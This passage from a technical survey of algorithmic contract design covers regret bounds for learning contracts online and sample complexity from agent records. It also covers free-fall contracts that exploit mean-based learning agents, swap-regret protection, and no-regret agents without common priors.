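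A budget makes the problem much harder when each agent also has several actions. For submodular $f$, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee any finite approximation factor, even with demand queries, although a constant factor is possible with a budget alone or several actions alone. For gross substitutes, value queries are enough for a constant factor. For additive $f$, the principal can get as close to the optimum as she likes under any budget. Feldman describes the additive result as the first approximation scheme for teams whose members have several actions, with or without a budget.

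Equal pay is another common constraint, and it is expensive when agents differ in their costs of working or their contributions, because every agent must get the share that the hardest one to motivate needs. For submodular $f$ and agents who only choose whether to work, requiring equal pay can reduce the principal's profit by a factor that grows in proportion to $\ln n/\ln\ln n$. Letting some agents earn up to, say, twice as much as others reduces this loss by at most a constant factor.

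## How fast can a principal learn a good contract by trial?

Every method so far assumes that the principal knows what the agent's actions cost and lead to, or can look this up. A company that posts small jobs on a crowdsourcing site often knows neither. It can offer a bonus for good work, see the resulting work, and change the bonus for the next job.

Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014), in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, turned this into a learning problem that most later work has kept. In each of $T$ rounds, the principal posts a contract and a new agent arrives. His type, meaning his costs and the outcome probabilities of his actions, comes at random from a distribution she doesn't know. He takes the action that is best for him, she sees the outcome and pays accordingly, and the next round begins. She never learns his type or his action. (An agent who stays for many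 rounds and learns from them is a different problem.)

Rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1, so a regret of 0.01 a round means the principal loses 1% of the highest possible reward.

### A small change in pay can change the work

Computer scientists call repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The usual method averages what each option has earned, adds a bonus that shrinks each time the option is tried, and picks the option with the highest total. It therefore retries neglected options now and then but soon tries poor ones only rarely.

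Because outcomes are random, the principal needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tries to notice that one option earns $\delta$ more than another. With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, the principal can try each option about $T/K$ times, so differences smaller than about $\sqrt{K/T}$ go unnoticed. Losing that much in every round adds up to a regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$.

A principal can test only some of the infinitely many possible contracts. This works if similar contracts earn her similar amounts, but often they don't. In the running example, she keeps 3.5 under $(0,0,3)$. If she pays 2.99 for the top outcome instead, the agent switches to action 2 and she keeps 2.5.

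### Learning a share

With a linear contract, raising the agent's share never moves the agent to an action with a lower expected reward, so a share that is $\varepsilon$ too high costs the principal at most $\varepsilon$ a round.

Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, derive the learning rate from this. Suppose she tests only the shares $0, \varepsilon, 2\varepsilon$ and so on up to 1. One of them is above the best share by less than $\varepsilon$, so limiting herself to this list costs her at most $T\varepsilon$ over all the rounds. The list has about $1/\varepsilon$ shares, and finding the best of them costs about $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. A finer list lowers the first cost and raises the second. The two are equal when

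$$T\varepsilon = \sqrt{T/\varepsilon}, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon = T^{-1/3},$$

and the total regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, this means about a hundred shares and a loss of 1% a round from each of the two sources. The full theorem includes a logarithmic factor that this sketch leaves out, and it guarantees an average loss of at most 4.8% over a million rounds. The guarantee is the same however many actions, outcomes and types there are.

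No method can improve on the order $T^{2/3}$. The proof uses a problem much like the equal-revenue instance. Suppose an agent has five actions that succeed with probabilities 0.50, 0.56, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.83. His costs make him move up one action at each of the shares 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and each of these shares leaves the principal 0.5, up to rounding. If the third action costs 0.001 less, the agent switches to it at a share of about 0.186, which leaves the principal 0.509.

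The principal has to find this one slightly better share among many that look the same. If the actions are $\varepsilon$ apart, there are about $1/\varepsilon$ candidates. The right one is better by only about $\varepsilon$, so each candidate takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries to check. The search therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds, and she loses about $\varepsilon$ a round until it ends. If the horizon $T$ is about $1/\varepsilon^3$, then $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-1/3}$ and her regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

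This argument needs only one type of agent, but the number of his actions has to grow with $T$. Linear contracts are faster to learn if there are few actions and types. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli report in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) that Francesco Bacchiocchi and co-authors achieved regret of order $\sqrt{ndT}$ for $n$ actions and $d$ types, as long as $n$ is small compared with $T$. Poiani and co-authors also cite a 2023 result by Dütting and three co-authors for a principal who sees the average profit from each share she posts instead of one random outcome. Her regret grows no faster than $\log\log T$, which is less than 3 for a million rounds. So most of the regret from learning a share comes from the randomness of the outcomes.

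### Learning a general contract

With several payments, paying more is no longer safe. If the principal starts from $(0,0,3)$ and raises the middle payment to 0.2 and the top one to 3.1, the agent now prefers action 2, and the principal keeps 2.35.

AgnosticZooming, an algorithm by Ho and colleagues, starts by dividing the space of contracts into coarse cells. It treats each cell as one option and splits the cells that look promising. Its regret is of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where the "width dimension" $d$ is small for well-behaved problems. In the worst case, it does no better than a uniform grid.

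This guarantee compares the principal only with the best contract on a list fixed in advance, such as all contracts that pay in whole cents. It also covers only payments that never fall as results improve, and it assumes that of any two effort levels, one always makes good results more likely. Because of the jumps, Ho and colleagues could not say in general how much worse the best contract on the list might be than the best contract overall.

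Zhu and colleagues removed these restrictions by finding that the principal never loses much if she moves every payment a small fraction of the way towards her own reward for that outcome. The same shift protects a contract against an agent who responds imperfectly.

A test contract doesn't have to lie exactly on this line, as long as its sideways distance from the line is much smaller than its distance along it. Every contract therefore has a narrow cone of safe substitutes, which starts at the contract and opens towards the principal's rewards. Zhu and colleagues choose the test contracts so that each of these cones contains one. For steps of length $\varepsilon$, the sideways error can be only about $\varepsilon^2$. With $m$ outcomes there are $m-1$ sideways directions, so the principal needs about $\varepsilon^{-2(m-1)}$ lines with $1/\varepsilon$ steps on each, or $\varepsilon^{-(2m-1)}$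 test contracts in all. Balancing the two sources of regret as before gives a total regret of order $T^{1-1/(2m+1)}$.

For two outcomes, this is $T^{4/5}$. But if one of the two outcomes is worthless, the best contract is a share, which she can learn with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. This suggested that a better method might exist. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) gives one with regret of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

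Part of the gain comes from searching over one fewer dimension. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which action the agent prefers, so the principal can set the lowest payment to zero and search only the $m-1$ differences between payments.

The rest comes from a new way of measuring how close two contracts are. Suppose the only outcomes are failure and success, a bonus of 0.30 makes the agent succeed 80% of the time, and a bonus of 0.29 makes him succeed 50% of the time. The bonuses are close, but the profits are far apart. Adding to each bonus the success probability it produces gives 1.10 and 0.79, which are also far apart. A higher bonus never makes success less likely, so a difference in the bonuses can't cancel out a difference in the probabilities. Two contracts with similar sums must therefore have similar payments and outcomes, and so similar profits. With more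 outcomes, there is one such sum for each of the $m-1$ payment differences, and the same argument applies to all of them together.

A grid over these sums needs only about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ points. The principal doesn't know the probabilities, so she doesn't know which contract has a given sum, but she can find it by adjusting the payments. If the target is 1.10, she posts a bonus, sees whether the job succeeds, and computes the bonus plus 1 for a success or plus 0 for a failure. She lowers the bonus when the result is above 1.10 and raises it when the result is below, by smaller and smaller amounts. She runs one such search for each grid point and uses the usual bandit method to choose which search gets the next round. Balancing $T\varepsilon$ against $\sqrt{T\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}}$ gives $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(m+1)}$ and the rate above.

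### Counting the outcomes

Ai and colleagues also prove that no method has a better exponent. As with shares, they hide one slightly better contract among many, this time about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ of them. Checking each one takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so finding the better one takes about $\varepsilon^{-(m+1)}$ rounds.

Zhu and colleagues had already published a lower bound of order $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$, where $m$ is supposed to be the number of outcomes. But for two outcomes this would be $T^{3/4}$, and the new method achieves $T^{2/3}$. The contradiction disappears on a closer look at their proof, which uses $m$ outcomes plus a worthless "null" outcome. If $m$ counts all the outcomes, their bound becomes $T^{m/(m+1)}$, the same as the 2026 rate. (Ho and colleagues leave out the null outcome too.)

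Ai and colleagues point to another error in the older proof, which arises when there are more than two outcomes. The older proof treats the agent's loss on each payment separately, but a single reduction in cost has to make up for all the losses. The proof by Ai and colleagues avoids this step. For three or more outcomes, the lower bound therefore depends on a proof from September 2026 that other researchers have had little time to check. The 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues still gives the older bounds.

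The table shows what the exponents mean for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| outcomes | loss per round, method of Zhu and colleagues | loss per round, best possible rate | rounds until the best rate gives a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 1% | $10^6$ |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 5 | 28% | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 52% | 28% | $10^{22}$ |

The theorem describes how regret grows in the very long run, but its constants and logarithmic factor are too large for it to guarantee anything useful over a million rounds. With ten outcomes, the new method's grid would have 32 points in each of nine directions. That means about 35 trillion searches, too many to start in a million rounds. Even with two outcomes, the logarithmic factor is over 100,000 at a million rounds.

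A principal with many outcomes and limited time may therefore do better to learn a share. In the running example, the best share earns 0.5 less per round than the best contract, a gap equal to 7% of the top reward. With ten outcomes, a principal who spent a million rounds learning a general contract would lose more than that per round on average, even if the constant factors were small.

### Few actions and well-behaved work

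The hardest problems give the agent a separate action for every place a good contract could be hidden, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. If there is only one type of agent and he has only $n$ actions, the contracts divide into at most $n$ regions, and he takes the same action throughout each one. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the principal could use this structure by estimating each action's outcome probabilities and cost from past outcomes.

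Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti showed in 2024 that having few actions helps. Poiani and colleagues give the regret of this method as $m^n T^{4/5}$, up to logarithms, for $m$ outcomes and $n$ actions. The exponent doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, but the factor $m^n$ does. With ten outcomes and three actions, that factor is 1,000, so the bound falls below the total reward at stake only after $10^{15}$ rounds. The general rate is now also $T^{4/5}$ for four outcomes, so the exponent is an improvement only for five or more.

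Chen and colleagues (2024) assumed that costlier actions make good results more likely and that effort has diminishing returns. Poiani and colleagues report the regret of Chen's method as order $m^{11/21}T^{20/21}$, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is polynomial in the number of outcomes, not exponential. But the exponent $20/21$ improves on the general one only when there are more than twenty outcomes, and with 21 outcomes the bound becomes meaningful only after more than $10^{14}$ rounds. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) also achieves a polynomial number of rounds by assuming diminishing returns, but only for agents who are all alike.

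A principal can learn much faster when the agent can only work or shirk. Poiani and colleagues assume that agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort, and that the principal knows the outcome probabilities of both actions. For example, a buyer who hires firms to train classifiers might know what careful and careless training usually produce, but not what care costs each firm.

A contract then affects the agent's choice only through the gap between its average pay for working and its average pay for shirking. Every agent whose cost of working is below this gap works. The principal can therefore search for the best gap, using the cheapest contract that creates each one.

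That contract pays first for the outcome that is the best evidence of work. Once this payment reaches the maximum of 1, the contract also pays for the next best outcome, which costs more per unit of gap. Overshooting the best gap can therefore be expensive, so an evenly spaced list of gaps would not be good enough. Poiani and colleagues space the list unevenly, to match how the cost grows with the gap, and show that it still needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ entries.

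The regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$, however many outcomes there are and even if an opponent chooses the order in which the agents arrive. If the same type arrives in every round, the regret falls to order $\sqrt T$, or about 0.1% a round over a million rounds. In that case, the principal posts a contract with a middling gap until she can tell from the outcomes whether the agent is working, halves the range of possible costs, and repeats. She then adds a small safety margin to the best contract for the cost she has found and uses it for the remaining rounds. Both rates are the best possible, up to logarithms. She can learn this fast largely because of what she already knows about the two actions. Ho, Zhu, Ai and their co-authors all assume she lacks that knowledge.

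### Learning from records

Sometimes the principal can study a sample of agents before she commits to a contract. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, suggests that a music platform that wants a new royalty rate could first run a pilot with some of its musicians. The model comes from a 2025 paper by Dütting, Feldman, Ponitka and Soumalias on the pseudo-dimension of contracts. In this model, the principal has records of randomly drawn agents, detailed enough to work out what each would do under any contract. She picks the contract that would have earned her the most from this sample.

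The contract the principal chooses may suit the sample but not the population, and this is more likely if she chooses from a more flexible class of contracts. The pseudo-dimension measures this flexibility. If each agent in a sample is given a profit target, a contract meets or misses each one. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest sample for which, under some choice of targets, the contracts in the class produce every possible pattern of hits and misses. If the pseudo-dimension is $d$, a sample of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the profit of the best contract in the class with probability $1-\delta$.

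For linear contracts, the pseudo-dimension is small. An agent with $n$ actions splits the range of shares into at most $n$ intervals, choosing the same action throughout each. Within an interval, the principal's profit falls as the share rises, so it crosses the target at most once. With $s$ agents, the pattern of hits and misses can change at most about $2sn$ times as the share varies, but a pseudo-dimension of $s$ requires all $2^s$ possible patterns to occur. For a thousand actions, this limits $s$ to 14. In general, the pseudo-dimension grows no faster than $\ln n$.

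General contracts can also be learned from a polynomial number of records if payments are limited. Poiani and colleagues use this to get regret of order $\sqrt{mT}$ for a principal who learns each agent's type after posting a contract to him. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, regret is about 0.3% a round, compared with 28% if she sees only outcomes. Regret is lower when she learns the type because she can then work out what every other contract would have earned, instead of learning only about the one she posted.

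Høgsgaard proves that for linear contracts the sample size does not need to depend on $n$. A sample of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, which matches a lower bound in the 2025 paper. The principal only needs to know what each share would have earned on average from the sample. The proof uses the fact that the expected reward never falls as the share rises. The result also holds for all shares at once, so she can compare any two of them.

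As stated, though, the theorem requires $6912\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ agents, or about 12 million to come within 0.05 of the best share with 95% probability. A cruder calculation, using a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that about 24,000 agents are enough if the principal tests only the 41 shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. Høgsgaard did not try to make the constants small, and the logarithm that the theorem removes makes little difference at this scale.

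These results are about how many records the principal needs, not how much computing time. To choose a share, she only has to compare a short list of candidates. Computing the best general contract for a sample of many different agents is hard, even approximately, for the same reason as when she knows all the types in advance.

Neural networks offer a practical way around this. The principal could train a network to predict her profit from the payments, then look for the payments with the highest prediction. But an ordinary network computes a continuous function, which blurs the jumps in profit where the agent changes his action. The best contracts tend to lie right next to these jumps, since otherwise she could lower the payments slightly and earn more. In the running example, her profit drops from 3.5 to 2.5 just below $(0,0,3)$, and a continuous curve through that drop would be wrong near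 the payments she is looking for. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (Wang, Dütting and three co-authors, 2023) proposes a network that can represent such jumps. Experiments support the method, but it comes with no bound on how many samples a new problem will need.

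## What can a principal extract from an agent that learns by trial?

A crowdsourcing principal who learns by trial meets a new agent in every round, and each agent already knows the costs and results of his actions. In many jobs, by contrast, the employer knows the work well, while a new hire stays for years and has to find out which effort is worthwhile.

Economists have studied long relationships between a principal and an agent who plans ahead, but the best contracts in that setting are usually too complicated to use. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) considers a simpler agent, such as an intern or a worker who joins a new team, who doesn't know how much effort the boss expects or what she will reward and adjusts as he goes. The paper models this agent as a no-regret learner, citing studies in which people in repeated strategic situations behave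 in roughly this way. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner earns nearly as much per round as the best single action would have earned him. Simple algorithms achieve this without any knowledge of the principal's plans.

### An agent who follows his running totals

One such algorithm is multiplicative weights. For each action $i$, the agent keeps a running total $\sigma_i$ of what he would have earned so far if he had taken that action in every round. He then picks action $i$ with probability

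$$\frac{e^{\eta\sigma_i}}{\sum_k e^{\eta\sigma_k}},$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that controls how strongly he favours the leader. If $\eta$ is 0.05, an action whose total is 20 behind the leader's is 37% as likely as the leader, and one that is 100 behind is less than 1% as likely.

Multiplicative weights is a mean-based learner, meaning that it picks an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's. Here $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. An agent can track these totals if he sees the payoff every action would have given, for instance by watching colleagues. If he sees only the payoff of the action he took, he can estimate the others, as the EXP3 variant does.

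These totals weight all past rounds equally and don't include the current round until it is over. If the principal has paid an average share $\bar\alpha$ over $t$ rounds, the total for action $i$ is $t(\bar\alpha R_i - c_i)$. So the agent takes the action that would be best for him if the share were $\bar\alpha$, whatever share she offers in the current round.

### Paying for half the rounds

Guruganesh and colleagues show what this allows in an example with three actions. The actions succeed with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 and cost the agent 0, 1/6 and 1/2, and success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent switches to action 2 when his share of the reward reaches 1/3, and to action 3 when it reaches 2/3. The principal keeps $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$ a round at the first share and $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac13$ at the second, so both are optimal static contracts.

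Now suppose she offers a hair more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second half. With 1,200 rounds, and ignoring the hair, the agent's totals develop like this:

| after round | share in the last 300 rounds | total for action 1 | total for action 2 | total for action 3 | agent has earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2/3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 600 | 2/3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
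| 900 | 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 0 |

In the first half, the totals for actions 2 and 3 each grow by 1/6 a round, and the slight extra pay puts action 3 ahead. When the pay stops, each round takes 1/2 off action 3's total but only 1/6 off action 2's, so the agent switches to action 2. He stays there for 600 unpaid rounds, because the total for doing nothing is always zero and action 2's total takes that long to fall from 100 to zero.

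The principal earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second.

| contract over 1,200 rounds | principal | agent | welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of 1/3 throughout | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| share of 2/3 throughout | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 2/3 for 600 rounds, then nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 |

That is 5/12 a round instead of 1/3. The agent ends with about zero, the same as at a constant share of 1/3 and $T/6$ less than at 2/3.

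He still has no regret in the technical sense, because the best single action over the whole period would also have earned him zero. He would have done better to work while the pay lasted and then stop, but the benchmark includes only strategies that repeat one action throughout.

The table assumes that the agent always takes the leading action. In a short relationship, he may take either of two actions when their totals are close. Against an agent who uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.05$, the principal's schedule earns her only about 420 over 1,200 rounds, but no constant share earns her much more than 300.

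### Why she pays first and then stops

Guruganesh and colleagues call this schedule a free-fall contract, because the agent falls through his actions once the pay stops. They prove that when the principal uses only linear contracts, some free-fall contract is optimal. She can earn its value against any mean-based learner, up to an amount that becomes negligible per round, and there is a mean-based learner against which no principal can earn more. She can fix the schedule before the first round and never needs to see what the agent does.

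The main step of the proof shows that any payment she makes during the fall would earn her more if she made it earlier. Suppose that, once the agent has dropped to action 2, she pays a share of 0.1 for the next 100 rounds. She could instead pay 2/3 for 15 rounds and nothing for 85, and the shares would have the same total. The first 15 rounds keep the average share at 2/3, where the tiny extra share keeps the agent on action 3, so the work succeeds every time instead of half the time. In the other 85 rounds he takes action 2, as he would have anyway. She gains 2.5, and by repeating the step she can move every payment to the front.

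To find the best schedule, she only has to decide at which critical value the average share should start and at which it should end. These two numbers fix the time she has to pay:

$$\text{fraction of rounds with pay} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}}{\alpha_{\text{start}}},$$

which in the example is $\tfrac13 \big/ \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$. With $n$ actions there are about $n^2/2$ pairs to compare.

The same form is optimal when the principal picks any one contract, linear or not, and varies only its scale. In the running example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the contract $(0,0,3)$ earns her 3.5 a round. If she offers it for two thirds of the rounds and then pays nothing, the agent drops to action 2 and stays there until the end. She then averages $\tfrac23 \cdot 3.5 + \tfrac13 \cdot 4 \approx 3.67$ a round, and the agent's average gain falls from 0.5 a round to zero.

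If the principal can also change the proportions between the payments, free fall is no longer always best. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four actions and four outcomes in which no free-fall contract earns more than 0.753 a round, while another schedule earns at least 0.764. Nobody had a general method for finding the best schedule. The researchers could use a linear program to compute the best payments for a given sequence of actions, but they knew no limit on how long or complicated the best sequence might be.

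Results on general games suggest that finding the principal's best plan could be difficult. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can plan near-optimal play against multiplicative weights unless P = NP. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners and showed that it holds even if the planner randomises. The planner falls short by a fixed amount in every round, so a longer relationship doesn't help. But both proofs use games that need not resemble contracts. In a contract, the principal's choices are payments, which help the agent exactly as much as they cost her, and this structure may make planning easier.

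### When the agent gains too

The principal's extra profit does not always reduce what the agent earns. In the equal-revenue instance, where four actions bring in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the principal keeps 1 at every critical value. If the free action brings in slightly more than 1, her best static contract pays nothing, and the agent earns nothing.

The principal's best free-fall contract pays a share of 0.999 for 90% of the rounds. During that time the agent takes the costliest action and gains 2.7 a round, and she keeps 1. After she stops paying, he takes the third action for 0.8% of the rounds, which brings in 100 each time, and the second for the remaining 9%, which brings in 10 each time. Averaged over all rounds, she earns 2.63 instead of 1, and he earns 0.9 instead of 0. The early pay gets him to do work that a static contract would not have paid for, and they share the value it creates.

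Guruganesh and colleagues prove that in a family of cases like this one, welfare grows by a factor of order $n$ and the agent's payoff by a factor of order $\log n$. The result still holds if the numbers change slightly, but it requires a static optimum that leaves most of the welfare unused. If the costliest action were very slightly better for the principal than the free one, her static contract would offer 0.999 in every round, and the agent would lose two thirds of his 2.7 a round when she moved to free fall.

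This line of research began with auctions, where the learner fares worse than under contracts. Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao, Jon Schneider and Matthew Weinberg introduced mean-based learners in a 2018 paper on selling to a buyer who learns how to bid, and showed that the seller can take the whole welfare, leaving such a buyer with nothing. The seller's auction alternates between ordinary sales and huge charges, which is hard to imagine in practice, while free fall needs only one contract and a date to end it.

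### Not knowing when it ends

That date depends on how long the relationship will last. If the job in the three-action example turns out to last 2,400 rounds, the agent will stop working after round 1,200 unless the principal pays again. She can go back to a share of 1/3 and earn the static profit from then on, for a total of 900 instead of 800. The extra 100 is the same as before, but it is spread over twice as many rounds. Over 12,000 rounds, it would be 2.5% of the static profit.

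Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this fading is unavoidable. To earn more than the static contract, the principal has to let the average share fall, and it can't fall below zero. To stay ahead by a fixed percentage at every possible end date, she has to lower the average share by the same amount each time the length of the relationship is multiplied by some fixed factor. In the example, the formula in their proof shows that she can't guarantee a 25% advantage if the longest possible relationship is more than about 7.4 times as long as the shortest. For a 10% advantage, the limit is about 150 times. Both figures are upper limits, so the guarantee may become impossible at much smaller ratios.

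If a dynamic contract beats the static one for a known end date, then for any range of possible end dates the principal can still guarantee a small gain by choosing at random among schedules that aim at different dates. The agent, by contrast, doesn't need to know when the relationship ends to achieve no regret.

### A learner that free fall cannot exploit

In the three-action example, the agent could have earned 100 more by replacing every play of action 2 with action 1. A learner has no swap regret if no such replacement would have gained him a significant amount per round. Against such a learner, no schedule earns the principal more than the best static contract. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved this for general games in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019).

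For contracts, we can group the rounds by the action the agent took and average the contracts within each group. If another action were clearly better for him under a group's average contract, he would have gained by switching to it throughout that group, so he would have swap regret. An agent with little swap regret must therefore be nearly best-responding to each average contract. Payoffs are linear in the payments, so the principal earned about as much in each group as she would have by offering its average contract throughout, which is at most about the static optimum.

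If the agent has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect him. Replacing every use of one action with the other is the same as always playing the other, and the regret benchmark already includes that alternative. Free fall requires an intermediate action that the agent can drop to, which an agent who can only work or shirk lacks.

### When the principal makes no promises

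These results describe what happens in the long run. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) measure how quickly it happens, using a model that also covers other problems in which one side tries to influence the other. The principal does not commit to anything. In each round, the agent chooses how to act based on past rounds, and then the principal sets that round's payments. She could pay nothing every time, but the agent would learn to expect it.

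Lin and Chen show that she loses little by being unable to promise. Let $U^*$ be her profit per round from the best static contract when the agent always takes his best action, and let $\delta$ be the agent's average regret per round. Suppose payments are at most $P$ and rewards at most $R$, and that for every action some contract makes it better for the agent than all the others by at least $G$. By using one suitable contract in every round, she gets at least

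$$U^* - 2\sqrt{\frac{2(R+P)P}{G}}\,\sqrt{\delta}.$$

The principal only needs to know a bound on the agent's regret, not his algorithm. If the agent is instead a no-swap-regret learner and $\delta$ is his average swap regret, she gets at most $U^* + \tfrac{P}{G}\,\delta$, even if she knows his algorithm and changes the contract every round.

In the three-action example, with payments of at most 1, $G$ is 1/12 and $U^*$ is 1/3. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, the principal may fall short of 1/3 by up to 0.14, but she can't exceed it by more than 0.0012. The bounds differ because an average shortfall of 0.0001 for the agent can mean that 1% of the time he takes an action that is worse for him by 1%, and she can lose the whole reward when he does. If his mistakes favour her, a slightly different contract would have made the same actions his true best responses, and no contract earns more than $U^*$ from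 an agent who responds exactly. Lin and Chen prove that the square root in the bound on her shortfall is unavoidable in general, using an example in which one side persuades the other by revealing information.

They also show that mean-based learners can be exploited outside contracts. A sender knows which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals to a receiver, who learns from experience what each signal means. Halfway through, the sender swaps the meanings. The receiver's totals still reflect the old meanings, so the sender earns about 1/2 a round, whereas the best fixed way of signalling earns her 0.

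The protection that no-swap-regret learning gives covers only agents without private information. Lin and Chen point to auctions and other games in which a principal does much better than her static optimum against a no-swap-regret learner who has private information. In 2024, Guruganesh and colleagues listed contracts for a learner with a hidden type and contracts for a team of learners as open questions.

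### Which algorithm should the agent's owner choose?

If the agent is software, someone decides how it learns. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) shows that a no-swap-regret algorithm protects its owner from manipulation, but that in some games both sides gain when the learner can be manipulated. In the equal-revenue instance, a mean-based agent earns its owner 0.9 a round, while a no-swap-regret agent earns nothing because the principal has no reason to pay it. In the three-action example, the mean-based agent earns nothing, and the no-swap-regret agent earns up to 1/6, depending on which of two equally profitable contracts the principal picks.

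An owner who doesn't know which opponent her algorithm will face has some reason to choose a no-swap-regret learner. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves that for every learner with high swap regret, there is some opponent against whom any no-swap-regret learner does strictly better. No algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret learner against every opponent and better against some. But a few learners with high swap regret also have this second property, so it doesn't single out one best choice.

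*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that the owner can efficiently compute the best no-regret algorithm for her to commit to if she can say how likely each kind of opponent is. The commitment matters, since the principal in the equal-revenue instance pays 0.999 early on only because she expects unpaid work later. An owner who planned to switch her agent off when the pay stopped would gain once, but a principal who expected this would never make the early payments.

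### How realistic is an agent who keeps working for nothing?

The model's weak point is the 600 unpaid rounds. Anyone who reads a contract that pays nothing will stop working, and so will software that takes the current offer as an input. Free fall works only on an agent who responds to past pay rather than current terms. This fits unwritten incentives, such as a manager's praise or the chance of promotion. Guruganesh and colleagues also mention credit scoring, where the rules are kept secret to stop people from gaming them.

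It also requires the agent to have a long memory. If the agent in the example counted only the last 100 rounds, his average share would fall from 2/3 to 1/3 after 50 unpaid rounds, and he would then stop. Such an agent gives up the no-regret guarantee but is much harder to exploit this way.

Many AI agents do not learn on the job. In an experiment in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the principal tries 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds against an agent trained beforehand and then frozen. The agent's responses can't change with its pay, so there are no running totals for her to exploit. A mean-based model better describes an agent whose owner keeps retraining it on its earnings.

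Other researchers give the agent different flaws. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports Liu and Ratliff's result that a principal can still learn good payments at a nearly optimal rate when agents act on their own estimates and may experiment however they like. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent disagree about how the agent's actions change his situation, and the principal must infer his beliefs before setting the payments.

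## What can a principal guarantee when agents look ahead, compete or learn at the same time?

A free-fall contract would not work on an agent who looked ahead, because he would stop working as soon as the pay stopped. But he might work less today in the hope of better terms tomorrow. Both sides may also be unsure how hard the work is, and the principal may have to choose between several candidates.

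### Learning without shared beliefs

In the basic model, both sides know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, which economists call a common prior. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops this assumption. In each round the principal posts a contract, the agent acts, and both then see the state, meaning the circumstances that determined what each action would lead to. The states can come in any order, and the agent's work doesn't affect the next one, whereas in a job with many steps it can.

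The principal wants to do as well as the best fixed contract would have done, given how the agent would have responded to it. Computer scientists call the shortfall policy regret. No method keeps it low against every possible agent, because an agent who disliked her first offer might never work again. She therefore has to assume something about him, and the obvious assumption is that he is a no-regret learner.

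This is not enough, as a version of one of their examples shows. Success is worth 2 to the principal, and working on a task costs the agent 1. Moderate tasks succeed only if he works, and impossible ones always fail. Suppose eight of every ten tasks are moderate, two are impossible, and the principal pays 1.5 for each success. An agent who can't tell them apart works on all ten and earns $8 \cdot 1.5 - 10 = 2$, while the principal keeps 4. An agent who recognises the moderate tasks could earn 4 by working on those eight. But he could work on only four of them, earn the same 2 as the first agent, and leave the principal only 2.

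This lazy agent has no regret, because the best single action would also have earned him 2. He has no swap regret either, because four of the six tasks he skipped would have succeeded, and working on all six would have earned him $4 \cdot 1.5 - 6 = 0$. He can therefore choose to be lazy or diligent, and his choice can depend on the principal. If he is diligent only with principals whose first offer was 1.5, a principal who opened with 1.4 and then switched to 1.5 loses 2 on every ten tasks from then on, and she could not have known this in advance.

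Camara and colleagues compare such an agent to the hare in the fable, who can nap and still meet a time limit that would make the tortoise hurry. They propose a stricter limit, on what they call counterfactual internal regret. This measure compares the agent with someone who uses everything the agent's own behaviour reveals, including what he would have done under other contracts. The lazy agent would have worked on the other four moderate tasks if the first offer had been 1.5, so he can evidently recognise them. By this standard he falls short by 2 on every ten tasks.

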